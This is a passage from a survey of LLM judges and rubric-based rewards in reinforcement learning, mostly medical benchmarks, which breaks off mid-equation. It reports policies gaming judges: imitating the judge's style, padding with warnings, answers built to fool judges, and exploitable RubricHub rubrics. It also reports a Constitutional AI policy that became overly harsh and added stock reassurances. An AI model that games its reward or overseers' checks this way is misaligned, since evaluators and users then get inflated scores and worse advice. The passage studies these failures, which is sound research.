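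The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas examined. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the grades, so a few unusually harsh doctors can't explain the disagreement. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. In the headache example, doctors might agree more if the patient had said whether the pain came on suddenly.

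In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) built a similar benchmark for law and finance. At the data company Scale AI, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks with 10 to 30 criteria each. Each criterion had to test only one thing and be objective enough that most readers would agree on whether an answer met it. Independent experts reviewed the criteria and agreed 93.9% of the time that they were valid.

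To test the judges, two experts and three models graded answers to 101 of these tasks. The experts' macro-F1 with each other was 0.813. Against the experts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini averaged 0.80, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.765. Measured by kappa, the two OpenAI models agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other, at about 0.60 against 0.59. The differences are too small to say which is better, and the team chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

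PRBench's higher figures may come from its more objective criteria, but the choice of tasks and answers could matter more. Within HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas found that the wording and length of the criteria and answers explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

In both benchmarks, the best judges roughly matched a human expert. But macro-F1 doesn't distinguish random mistakes from systematic biases that a policy can exploit. A single judge has the same biases every time, whereas the doctors on a large panel probably have different ones.

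### Tests from 2026

The largest recent comparison is in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 medical cases with 30 criteria each. Two groups of physicians graded answers from 11 models to 250 of the cases, making 82,500 decisions per group. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.772. As judges, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.759 against the physicians, and Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, averaged 0.777. Training Qwen3-8B on physicians' decisions about other models' answers raised its score to 0.826.

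GPT-5.1 agreed less with the physicians partly because it graded more strictly. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. This strictness affected the scores more than the ranking. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.1 and the trained judge agreed on four of the top five models.

Agreement is weaker when judges compare whole answers from strong systems. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), model judges made the same head-to-head comparisons as clinical specialists. The judges usually agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but ranked the rest differently. The average correlation was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means none. Combining several judges lowered the correlation to −0.067. The judges also reported larger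 differences between the systems than the specialists did.

*Beyond the Individual* (2026) reports a more favorable result. Physicians and a model judge used the same rubrics to score clinical notes that three models had written for 50 cases, and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.664 to 0.862. But these correlations measure agreement on individual notes, which can vary a lot in quality, whereas the other study measures agreement on the ranking of a few competing systems. A judge may reliably distinguish good notes from poor ones and still fail to rank systems that are nearly equal.

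An average can also hide differences between criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped only a little. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion, since it may recognize complete answers but not safe ones.

Agreement on the criteria also doesn't show what the criteria leave out, like the dangerous dose of painkillers in the headache example. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one error into each of a set of medical answers, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication. Clinical reviewers judged that about 80% of a sample of these errors would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the rubric scores on HealthBench and two other benchmarks often stayed the same. Rubrics caught errors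 best when a criterion named the relevant fact, and missed many that their authors hadn't anticipated.

### Known biases

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues ran the classic experiments on judge bias. To test for *position bias*, they had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, then had judges compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first. The test is harsh because the two answers often barely differed, but answers from a single policy are often just as similar.

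Developers can correct for position bias by asking the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and treating a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments. A judge that scores one answer at a time against a rubric avoids the problem.

*Length bias* is harder to remove. The same team took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items, and put the reworded list in front of the original. This made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

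This test held the content fixed, which matters because a preference for long answers isn't always a mistake. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalyzed the MT-Bench data and found that longer answers won more often with both human graders and GPT-4, and some of those answers were presumably better.

Newer judges still have trouble with length. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini-3-Flash assess 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, including whether each reply was the right length. The model caught 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found, using 375 controlled pairs of answers, that length bias varies between model families, so a correction that works for one developer's judge may fail for another's.

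In the original study, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to determine whether model judges show *self-preference*, a tendency to favor their own answers. Compared with human graders, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 a 25% higher one, but both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. A controlled test is difficult because it requires rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

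*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor writing like its own, could distort comparisons between models even when overall agreement with humans looks high. In GRPO training, a bonus that is the same for every answer cancels out. But self-preference does harm if some answers resemble the judge's writing more than others, because the policy can then raise its score by imitating the judge's style.

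Finally, rubrics can give points to empty or generic answers. The patient rubric gives 3 of its 15 points for not promising the woman that she is well. An empty reply makes no promises, so it would score 0.2. In *Autorubric*'s formula, the score on a rubric with only penalties starts at 1 and drops for each fault, so an empty reply with none of those faults would get full marks.

On the ClinConsensus benchmark, answers from 11 models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as those for disclaimers and polite communication, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the particular case. In about half of the cases, an answer could reach the threshold of 10 criteria out of 30 by meeting general criteria alone, though only about 1% of the answers that reached it did so. However, nobody had trained these models against the ClinConsensus rubrics, so training hadn't rewarded them for relying on general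 criteria.

### Grading questions the judge can't answer

As Wolfe noted, model judges grade poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, swapping the order of the answers to get 20 trials. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of them, including on a problem it could solve when asked separately. Reading a wrong solution seems to have led it into the same mistake.

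Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate conversation, then showing it that answer as a reference while it graded, cut them to 3. Being able to solve a problem is therefore not enough to grade it well, and a reference answer helps. But GPT-4 wrote the reference itself, so this method can't help with problems it gets wrong, which need a reference from someone who knows the answer.

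A detailed rubric can supply knowledge that a weaker judge lacks. Farrow and colleagues had three judges of different strength grade 490 pairs of medical answers, using three kinds of rubric. In each pair, one answer was correct and the other contained a convincing error. The stronger judges did much better than the weaker ones with a single generic rubric, but the difference narrowed when the rubrics stated specific medical facts.

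On the hardest errors, the specific rubrics scored 0.792 on a measure where 1 means the correct answer always scores higher and 0.5 is chance. Removing the fact-checking criteria lowered this to 0.662 and raised the share of tied scores from 3.6% to 39%. Even with those criteria, the rubrics missed many errors, although the language model that wrote them had background information about the correct answer.

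Rao and Callison-Burch report an older experiment that supports this. Sonkar and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small model that classifies text and can't write answers, to grade students' chemistry answers against fixed criteria. It was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 70.9% for GPT-4 without examples and 80.7% for Gemini-3-Flash with five examples. The comparison favors RoBERTa, which had learned from many human grades for the same criteria. But it shows that a model can check whether an answer contains a given point without being able to produce the answer.

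For judgement tasks, a weak judge can probably apply a criterion like "asks whether the headache began suddenly". It will do much worse with "gives sound medical advice", which requires the judge to supply the medical knowledge. Experts can therefore help train a policy that knows more than its judge, but they have to put their knowledge into the criteria or reference answers, and they can't list every possible mistake.

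### When the answers change

All of these studies used a fixed set of answers, written by people or by models that had not been trained against the judge. During training, the policy keeps changing, and the judge's accuracy can change with it.

A calculation with Ren's figures shows one way this can happen. Llama-4 Maverick agreed with physicians on 88.7% of decisions when 85% of the criteria were met. If a policy's answers met only half of the criteria, agreement would fall to about 70%, even with the judge's two error rates unchanged. Those rates may also change, as in the earlier example of a judge that favors long answers.

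Agreement also depends on which model wrote the answers, even without such training. In ClinConsensus, the two groups of physicians agreed with a macro-F1 of 0.837 on answers from DeepSeek V3.2 but only 0.706 on answers from Kimi K2.5. The answers that were hard to grade were often broadly plausible but left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. If a model learned to write more answers like these, its answers would be harder to grade, even for experts.

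Farrow and colleagues cite an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less factually accurate. An agreement study done before training can't detect such a change. To find out whether a judge is still accurate, developers need experts to grade the model's new answers throughout training.

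## Training experiments with rubrics as the reward

Since 2025, several teams have tested whether a policy improves when it trains on a judge's grades, which an agreement study can't show. They trained policies on rubric scores using GRPO or a closely related algorithm.

### From a reference answer to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, ran the experiment that much of the later work builds on. Their method, which they developed at Scale AI, has four steps:

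1. A strong model reads a question together with a reference answer and writes criteria for that question. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning an error to avoid.
2. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, checks each answer against the criteria.
4. The share of the total weight that an answer earns becomes its reward, and GRPO updates the policy.

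The reward in the fourth step is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. The wording of a pitfall is positive ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns the points by not making the error.

Suppose a rubric for the headache patient has five criteria. Asking about warning signs and saying when to seek urgent care are essential. Explaining that most headaches are harmless is important, using calm language is optional, and promising her that she is well is a pitfall. A reply that asks about warning signs, explains that most headaches are harmless and avoids the promise meets three of the criteria. It earns 2.6 of a possible 3.9 points, or about 0.67, although it never tells her when to seek urgent care.

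This method is *explicit aggregation*. Gunjal and colleagues also tried *implicit aggregation*, in which the judge reads the answer and the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. This avoids the need to choose numerical weights and lets the judge consider how the criteria interact. But the developer can no longer see which criteria earned the mark, and the judge's own preferences can affect it. Implicit aggregation also requires fewer verdicts. With 16 answers and 7.5 criteria, it takes 16 verdicts per question instead of 120.

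The team built two training sets of about 20,000 questions each, one in medicine and one in science. The models that wrote the rubrics were supposed to produce between 7 and 20 criteria per question, and the average was 7.5. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150. The rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150, and fewer for the explanation. Most of this rubric checks for known facts and numbers. About half of the medical questions ask for a diagnosis, so the set probably resembles a medical exam more than messages from worried patients.

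A published science example shows how a rubric can go wrong. The question compares the solubility of boric acid in two liquids and asks about the effect of "immulcifiers", which is not a real word, probably a garbled "emulsifiers". The reference answer is a single sentence about solubility, so the model that wrote the rubric had to supply most of the seven criteria from its own knowledge. One gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers work. A policy trained on this rubric earns points for explaining something that doesn't exist and would lose them if it questioned the term.

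### How much the rubric adds

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric rewards with two simpler ones. In the first, the judge saw only the question and the answer and gave a score from 1 to 10. In the second, it also saw the reference answer. The second comparison matters more because the rubrics were also based on the reference answers. If rubrics do better than the first reward but no better than the second, the gain comes from the knowledge in the reference answer, not from writing it out as criteria.

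The first version of the paper came close to that result. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the policy trained on plain marks scored 0.249, the policy trained with reference answers 0.316, and the best rubric-trained policy 0.319. Giving the judge a reference answer therefore accounted for 0.067 of the 0.070 improvement. In the conference version, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) report relative gains over plain marks of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. For a model that answers 35% of the science questions correctly, a 7% relative gain is about 2.5 more correct answers per 100 questions.

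A second experiment gave rubrics a larger advantage. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain 1–10 mark | 23.9% |
| 1–10 mark with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, from reference answers | 35.9% |

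Training with rubrics based on the reference answers scored 4.2 points higher than training with the same answers alone. Rubrics written without reference answers did about as well as grading against reference answers, which is useful to a developer who has none. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric variant as significantly better than the reference-answer baseline, but a difference of 0.3 points on 1,000 conversations is probably noise.

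The physicians' rubrics did no better than the model-written ones. The same physicians had written the test's rubrics, so training on their criteria should have given a policy an advantage if matching the test's style were enough to raise the score. Perhaps a model that reads an approved answer writes criteria that a judge can apply more easily. Each policy was probably trained only once, so the 1.1-point difference could also be chance.

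### Which criteria help

In their main experiment, Gunjal and colleagues got worse results when they replaced the question-specific criteria with the same list for every question, which included items such as "the response is concise" and "contains correct information". This fits the earlier finding that judges do much worse when a criterion requires them to supply the knowledge themselves. A fixed list also gives most competent answers similar scores, so GRPO has little to learn from.

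The finer details of the rubrics made less difference. Policies trained only on essential criteria scored 34.9% on the HealthBench subset, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. Removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, the best result in the comparison. That gain may not be real, because policies trained with rubrics written by the same model from reference answers scored 35.9% in one experiment and 37.2% in the other.

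Negative criteria made no difference, which is surprising because in medicine avoiding a dangerous error can matter more than including another useful fact. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble predicting which errors the policy will make. Farrow and colleagues' experiments support this, since rubrics missed many inserted errors that the rubric writers hadn't anticipated. HealthBench's rubrics may also miss such errors, in which case a policy that learned to avoid them wouldn't score higher.

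Rubrics also helped weak judges. Policies trained with judges of various sizes scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 with plain marks. The gain was largest (0.047) with the weakest judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The choice of model to write the rubrics mattered somewhat more. Without reference answers, policies scored 34.2% with rubrics by GPT-4o and 31.9% with rubrics by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Even so, rubrics written by a model no larger than the policy worked as well as marks given with a reference answer.

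### Where the criteria come from

Later methods differ mainly in what the model uses to write the criteria. According to *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) generated checklists from the instruction and the ways candidate answers failed to follow it, then combined a judge's scores with checks by a program. They concluded that checklists are better than reward models for this kind of training.

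*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) focused on criteria that separate good answers from excellent ones. The researchers, mostly at the Chinese car maker Li Auto, built rubrics for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. For each question, several strong models first read an answer and wrote criteria. A model then merged these lists, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. Finally, it compared two of the best answers and added criteria for what made them exceptional. For a programming question, for example, "Is the code correct?" might become "Does the code handle this particular edge case efficiently?" Medical and writing questions averaged more than 30 criteria each.

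The last step addresses a problem that Zhang, Wang and colleagues identified in *Chasing the Tail*: errors in grading the best answers do the most damage. It also leaves models room to improve their scores. Even Qwen3-235B, which is much larger than the models the team trained, scored only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics.

The most informative test used the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* with new rubrics. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 47.7 on HealthBench after training with the original rubrics and 62.1 after training with the new ones. Since the questions and the starting model were the same, the better rubrics must account for most of the difference. But the new rubrics were also written by newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the three-step procedure may explain only part of the improvement.

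The full training recipe raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on HealthBench from 22.8 to 69.3, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5. The recipe starts with *rejection sampling*, in which several models answer each question and the model being trained learns to imitate the answer that scores highest on the rubric. This stage alone raised the score to 44.4. Reinforcement learning without this stage raised it to 66.2, so most of the gain doesn't depend on imitating other models.

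However, measuring from the base model exaggerates the gain, because a base model often doesn't answer the question at all. Qwen's finished version of the same model scored 46.7 without extended reasoning. The gain over that version is 22.6 points, which is still very large. Other researchers have since shown that models can exploit RubricHub's rubrics, so the size of the gain alone doesn't establish that the medical advice improved.

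Criteria can also target what the policy's answers leave out. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a model find these omissions by comparing the policy's answers with those of a stronger "teacher" model, then write criteria for them. They preferred criteria that contain the knowledge needed to apply them, such as "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding".

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also argue that many questions are too open for a good rubric. If someone asks a model to "explain machine learning", no rubric can cover all the good answers. They therefore rewrote such questions as specific scenarios with a definite core answer, and kept only those on which the policy passed between 20% and 50% of the time. Just asking a model to make a question narrower didn't work, because the model often invented a guideline or document that the question relied on.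 No answer to such a question could be correct, so the rubric ended up testing whether the policy refused.

Their policy's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, rose from 71.0 to 76.5. When they trained on rubrics for the original questions, the score fell to 68.6, so the rewriting was essential, at least in this setup. The method partly avoids the hardest judgement tasks during training by turning them into questions with more definite answers. The Arena-Hard result suggests that some of what the policy learns from these narrow questions carries over to open ones.

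For comparison, the same paper also trains on scores from a preference-trained reward model. This made the answers so long that they exceeded the benchmark's limits, and the Arena-Hard score fell to 25.8. A length penalty brought it back to 71.4, about where it had started. This result supports Viswanathan and colleagues' preference for checklists, although one unstable run isn't a strong test of reward models in general.

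Some methods also change the rubric during training, so that it keeps up with the policy. OnlineRubrics (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) draws new criteria from comparisons between pairs of answers. DR Tulu, a model for writing research reports, was also trained on changing rubrics. In Li and colleagues' tests, it scored 74.3 on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, close to GPT-5's 77.6. On the second version of Arena-Hard, it scored 29.6, compared with 72.5 for GPT-5. The policy seems to have become good at the kind of answer it trained on without becoming a good general assistant, but these scores don't show how much of this came from changing the rubrics and how much from the narrow training data.

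The right answer to a software task may depend on thousands of lines of existing code, so Agentic Rubrics has an agent explore the repository before it writes criteria for that project. Code usually has tests, so a developer can check these rubrics against an exact measure, which most judgement tasks lack.

### From many verdicts to one score

With a weighted sum, a reply can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. The reply that scored 0.67 on the headache rubric left out when to seek urgent care, but it could still score higher than a plain reply that included this advice and missed less important points. Giving essential criteria more weight reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

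Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used a stricter rule that gives zero reward to any answer that fails an essential criterion. The reply without advice on urgent care would therefore get zero. On hard questions, every answer may fail an essential criterion, which leaves GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from.

Yu and colleagues at Huawei tested their method on questions about images. They also used an exact check for each criterion where possible. If the answer had to state a time, for example, a language model found the time in the answer and a program compared it with the correct one. The language model never saw the correct time, so it couldn't copy it. About 61% of the criteria in a sample of their data allowed such a check.

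Compared with training only on whether the final answer was right, this method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7 with one set of training questions, and by 1.7 and 0.8 points with two others. Scores also tended to hold steady or improve for longer during a 1,000-step run. Because the method changed several things at once, the comparison doesn't show how much the zero-reward rule contributed. In a separate test on answers designed to fool the judge, exact checks reduced the share that received undeserved credit from 21.2% to 18.0%. That is still high for training, because a policy can repeat any trick that earns a reward.

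Yazdani and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, identified another problem with summing. Two answers can meet different criteria but receive the same total, and GRPO then treats them as equally good. Between 52% and 81% of criteria also received the same verdict for every answer in a group, so they had no effect on how the answers ranked.

One response is to change the weights as the policy changes. POW3R, a method by Tyagi and colleagues (2026), gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ. Yazdani and colleagues' own method, *Rubric Response Theory*, replaces the sum. It is based on *item response theory*, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability from the questions the student got right and wrong.

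Rubric Response Theory assumes that each answer has a hidden quality $z$ and that each criterion has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. Discrimination measures how sharply the criterion separates better answers from worse ones. The probability that an answer of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ is

$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the wording of the question and the criterion, and the judge's verdicts during training keep the predictions up to date. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts:

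$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_{j \text{ met}} \log P_j(z) + \sum_{j \text{ unmet}} \log\big(1 - P_j(z)\big) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

The last term pulls the estimate toward zero, the average quality, when there is little evidence.

Suppose three criteria have difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and every discrimination and $\sigma$ equal 1. One reply meets the two easier criteria and another meets the two harder ones. A sum with equal weights gives both two thirds of the points. Rubric Response Theory gives the first reply about 0.34 and the second about 0.25, because a fairly good reply would rarely fail the easiest criterion. But a reply that meets only one criterion scores higher if it meets the hardest (−0.25) than if it meets the easiest (−0.34).

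Yazdani and colleagues compared the methods by the share of available rubric points the policy earned, averaged over four datasets. Qwen3.5-4B started at 70.0%, and training on the weighted sum raised it to 73.8%. POW3R reached 74.7% and Rubric Response Theory 75.5%. But when they measured the share of criteria met, Rubric Response Theory scored 0.1 percentage points higher than the weighted sum for a Llama model and 0.2 lower for a smaller Qwen model. Each policy had only one training run, so it isn't clear that Rubric Response Theory improves quality in general.

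Training is faster when only the criteria that a model estimates to be most informative about the current answers are judged. Judging half of the criteria gave average scores within 0.1 points of those achieved with a weighted sum of all the criteria, and cut the time for a training step by about a quarter. Judging was the slowest part of each step, so judging fewer criteria could allow more training on the same budget.

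Rubric Response Theory also assumes that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion. This fails when criteria conflict, as they can in judgement tasks. For example, a more complete reply to the patient may be less calm and harder to read. The method also doesn't protect against a judge that favors long answers. When Yazdani and colleagues simulated a judge that was more lenient toward longer answers, simple summing stayed closer to the correct training signal than Rubric Response Theory did. In actual training, though, the policies trained with Rubric Response Theory wrote shorter answers than those trained on the weighted sum.

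### Gains on measures that were not the reward

Most of these improvements are on tests that resemble the reward. A policy trained on thousands of medical checklists learns to cover the points that checklists like HealthBench's usually contain. This is partly a real skill, since a good reply does mention warning signs. But the policy can also raise its score by adding warnings and details that a patient doesn't need.

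In some experiments the reward and the test have even more in common. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge both in training and for their main HealthBench results, so any judge bias the policy learned to exploit would also raise its test score. Li and colleagues took training questions from ResearchQA and also tested on it. Even if no test question appeared in training, the policy had practiced on questions of the same kind.

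Gains were smaller on tests with exact answers. Compared with Qwen's own finished version of the 14-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues gained 22.6 points on HealthBench and 20.3 on ResearchQA, but only 7.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They scored 58.5 there, while GPT-5, which their medical policy had beaten on HealthBench, scored 85.7. The team trained a separate policy for each of the five domains, so the HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond results come from different policies. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't refute the HealthBench result, because science questions don't measure how well a model communicates with patients. But it suggests that a high rubric score is weak evidence that a model knows as much as GPT-5.

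*QUBRIC* offers better evidence that a policy can learn something general. The policy trained only on general instructions, with Qwen3-235B judging its answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged two of the three tests on unfamiliar subjects. The policy's score rose from 54.0 to 62.8 on PLawBench, a Chinese test of legal reasoning, and from 64.5 to 68.8 on MuSR, a test with questions about long stories. MuSR questions have exact answers, so that gain can't be due to a lenient judge. PLawBench uses a judge and may reward the same well-organized style as the training rubrics. These results come from single runs.

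In a smaller experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on expert-written criteria for following complex instructions, at a judging cost of about $12. The model's average score on 81 validation prompts rose by 0.039 when scored by Gemini-3-Flash, the judge used in training. When a GPT model judged new answers from the original and trained models, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant. Rao and Callison-Burch had also picked the best of ten checkpoints on the same 81 prompts, which tends to exaggerate the 0.039 gain. The average training score peaked in the third of five training passes and then declined.

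Gunjal and colleagues work for Scale AI, which sells training data, including expert-written rubrics, and benefits if developers come to see rubrics as essential. Bing Liu and Yunzhong He, two members of the team, also worked on OnlineRubrics and POW3R, so these methods are not entirely independent confirmation. But the team's finding that model-written rubrics worked as well as physicians' rubrics hardly helps a company that sells the work of experts. A more important gap is that these comparisons rely on benchmarks and model judges. To find out whether rubric training gives patients better advice, experts would have to compare answers from before and after training without knowing which was which, much as experts have compared research plans from rubric-trained models.

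## Training experiments with judges that are themselves trained

In most of the rubric experiments, the judge was an existing model that stayed fixed while the policy changed. Developers can also train the judge, but this requires its own answer key, with the right verdict for each answer that the judge practices on. The experiments differ mainly in where those verdicts come from.

### Constitutional AI

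Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a harmless assistant without any human labels of harmful answers. The researchers, at Anthropic, wrote 16 principles instead. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, count the method among the early efforts to turn unspoken standards of quality into explicit ones. It has five steps:

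1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It criticizes each reply under a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, four times over.
2. A pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten replies.
3. The resulting model writes two answers to each prompt. A judge reads them with one of the principles and picks the less harmful answer.
4. A reward model learns from 182,831 of these AI choices about harmlessness, together with 135,296 human choices about helpfulness.
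5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy against the reward model.

Crowdworkers then compared the finished models in open-ended conversations. They judged the models trained on AI labels less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer an answer that gave reasons for objecting over an equally harmless one that avoided the question. The human labels used to train the rival models were collected earlier, without that instruction, and probably rewarded evasion, so those models had learned a different standard. But this also supports using written principles, because a developer can change the standard by editing a sentence instead of collecting new labels.

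When the policy trained for too long, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. The reward model presumably gave such reassurance high scores wherever it appeared.

### Judges that reason before they score

Bai and colleagues also let the judge reason step by step before choosing. This made large models more accurate on 438 test comparisons, but it made them almost certain of every verdict, and the policy learned to give more extreme answers. The researchers got better results by limiting the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Later work uses reinforcement learning to train the judge's reasoning.

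Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters. It reads a question and its candidate answers, writes principles suited to that question, evaluates the answers against them, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10.

Writing principles before grading doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. When GPT-4o did this on a set of difficult chat comparisons, its accuracy went from 76.1% to 75.9%. When Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, accuracy rose to 77.8%. They therefore trained DeepSeek-GRM to write principles that produce correct verdicts. In the reinforcement learning stage, which used 237,000 examples, the judge's reward was +1 if it gave its highest score to the answer labeled best, and −1 otherwise. The labels came from public and internal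 preference datasets, and from mathematics problems with known answers.

DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9% across four tests of judging, compared with 67.5% for a version that wrote no principles. Asking it again produces different principles and different scores, so Liu and colleagues added up the scores from 32 attempts, which raised the average to 71.0%. They also trained a separate model to predict which attempts were correct. Counting only the half it rated most likely to be correct raised the average to 72.8%, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o.

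Adding up scores also helps training by making two answers less likely to tie. A single attempt can only give an answer one of ten scores, but the total of 32 attempts can be anything from 32 to 320. However, a judge that writes out its reasoning is slow, and Liu and colleagues left its use in reinforcement learning to future work.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, avoided preference datasets altogether. The researchers, at Meta, manufactured 22,000 pairs of answers in which they already knew the better one:

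- For 17,000 ordinary user requests, a language model altered the request slightly and answered the altered version. That answer became the worse one.
- For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was one that reached the wrong result.

In the headache example, the altered request might come from someone whose headache started an hour ago. A reply to that person could be sensible and well written but wrong for the woman who has had a headache for three days. Judging therefore becomes a task with an answer key, and the judge earns 1 for picking the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. During training, the judge began to list criteria, write its own reference answers and recheck the candidates.

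The main test, a benchmark called PPE, has one part with votes by real users and another with answers that a program can check. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the right answer.

| Judge | User votes | Checkable answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, untrained as a judge | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| J1, 8B | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| Llama 70B, untrained as a judge | 65.9 | 65.7 |
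| J1, 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 attempts, filtered | 67.2 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek's conventional reward model | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0 | 76.5 |

Training improved the larger J1 by 7.2 points on checkable answers but only 0.4 points on user votes. There may be little room for improvement on the votes, since each records one person's choice and people often disagree. Another likely reason is that training on the manufactured pairs teaches a judge to notice answers that are wrong or miss the question. Few of those pairs contain two good answers, one better than the other, although a judge's errors in ranking the best answers do the most damage in training.

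Whitehouse and colleagues emphasize that J1 beats DeepSeek-GRM with a tenth of the data. The comparison is weak evidence about the training methods, because J1's starting model, Llama 70B, already scored 65.8% on PPE as a whole, against 65.2% for DeepSeek-GRM with all its extra attempts.

J1 also comes in a version that scores one answer at a time, which suits GRPO. It was trained on the same pairs and rewarded when it gave the better answer the higher score. On the checkable answers, the small version gave tied scores in 9.4% of cases, while the best small version that compares two answers changed its verdict in 28.7% of cases when the order of the answers changed. Both papers measured only how well the judges evaluate answers, not how well they train a policy.

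### Reading a reward model's preferences

A judge trained on preference labels also learns whatever biases the labels contain. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method for finding out what those are. ARGO, which they developed at OpenAI, searches for a written rubric that makes an ordinary judge choose like a given reward model. It repeats four steps:

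1. A language model writes candidate rubrics.
2. A fixed judge compares pairs of answers using each rubric, and the rubric's score is its agreement with the reward model.
3. Reinforcement learning makes rubrics like the higher-scoring ones more likely.
4. The results of earlier attempts go into the instructions for the next round.

The search minimizes the average over pairs of answers of

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

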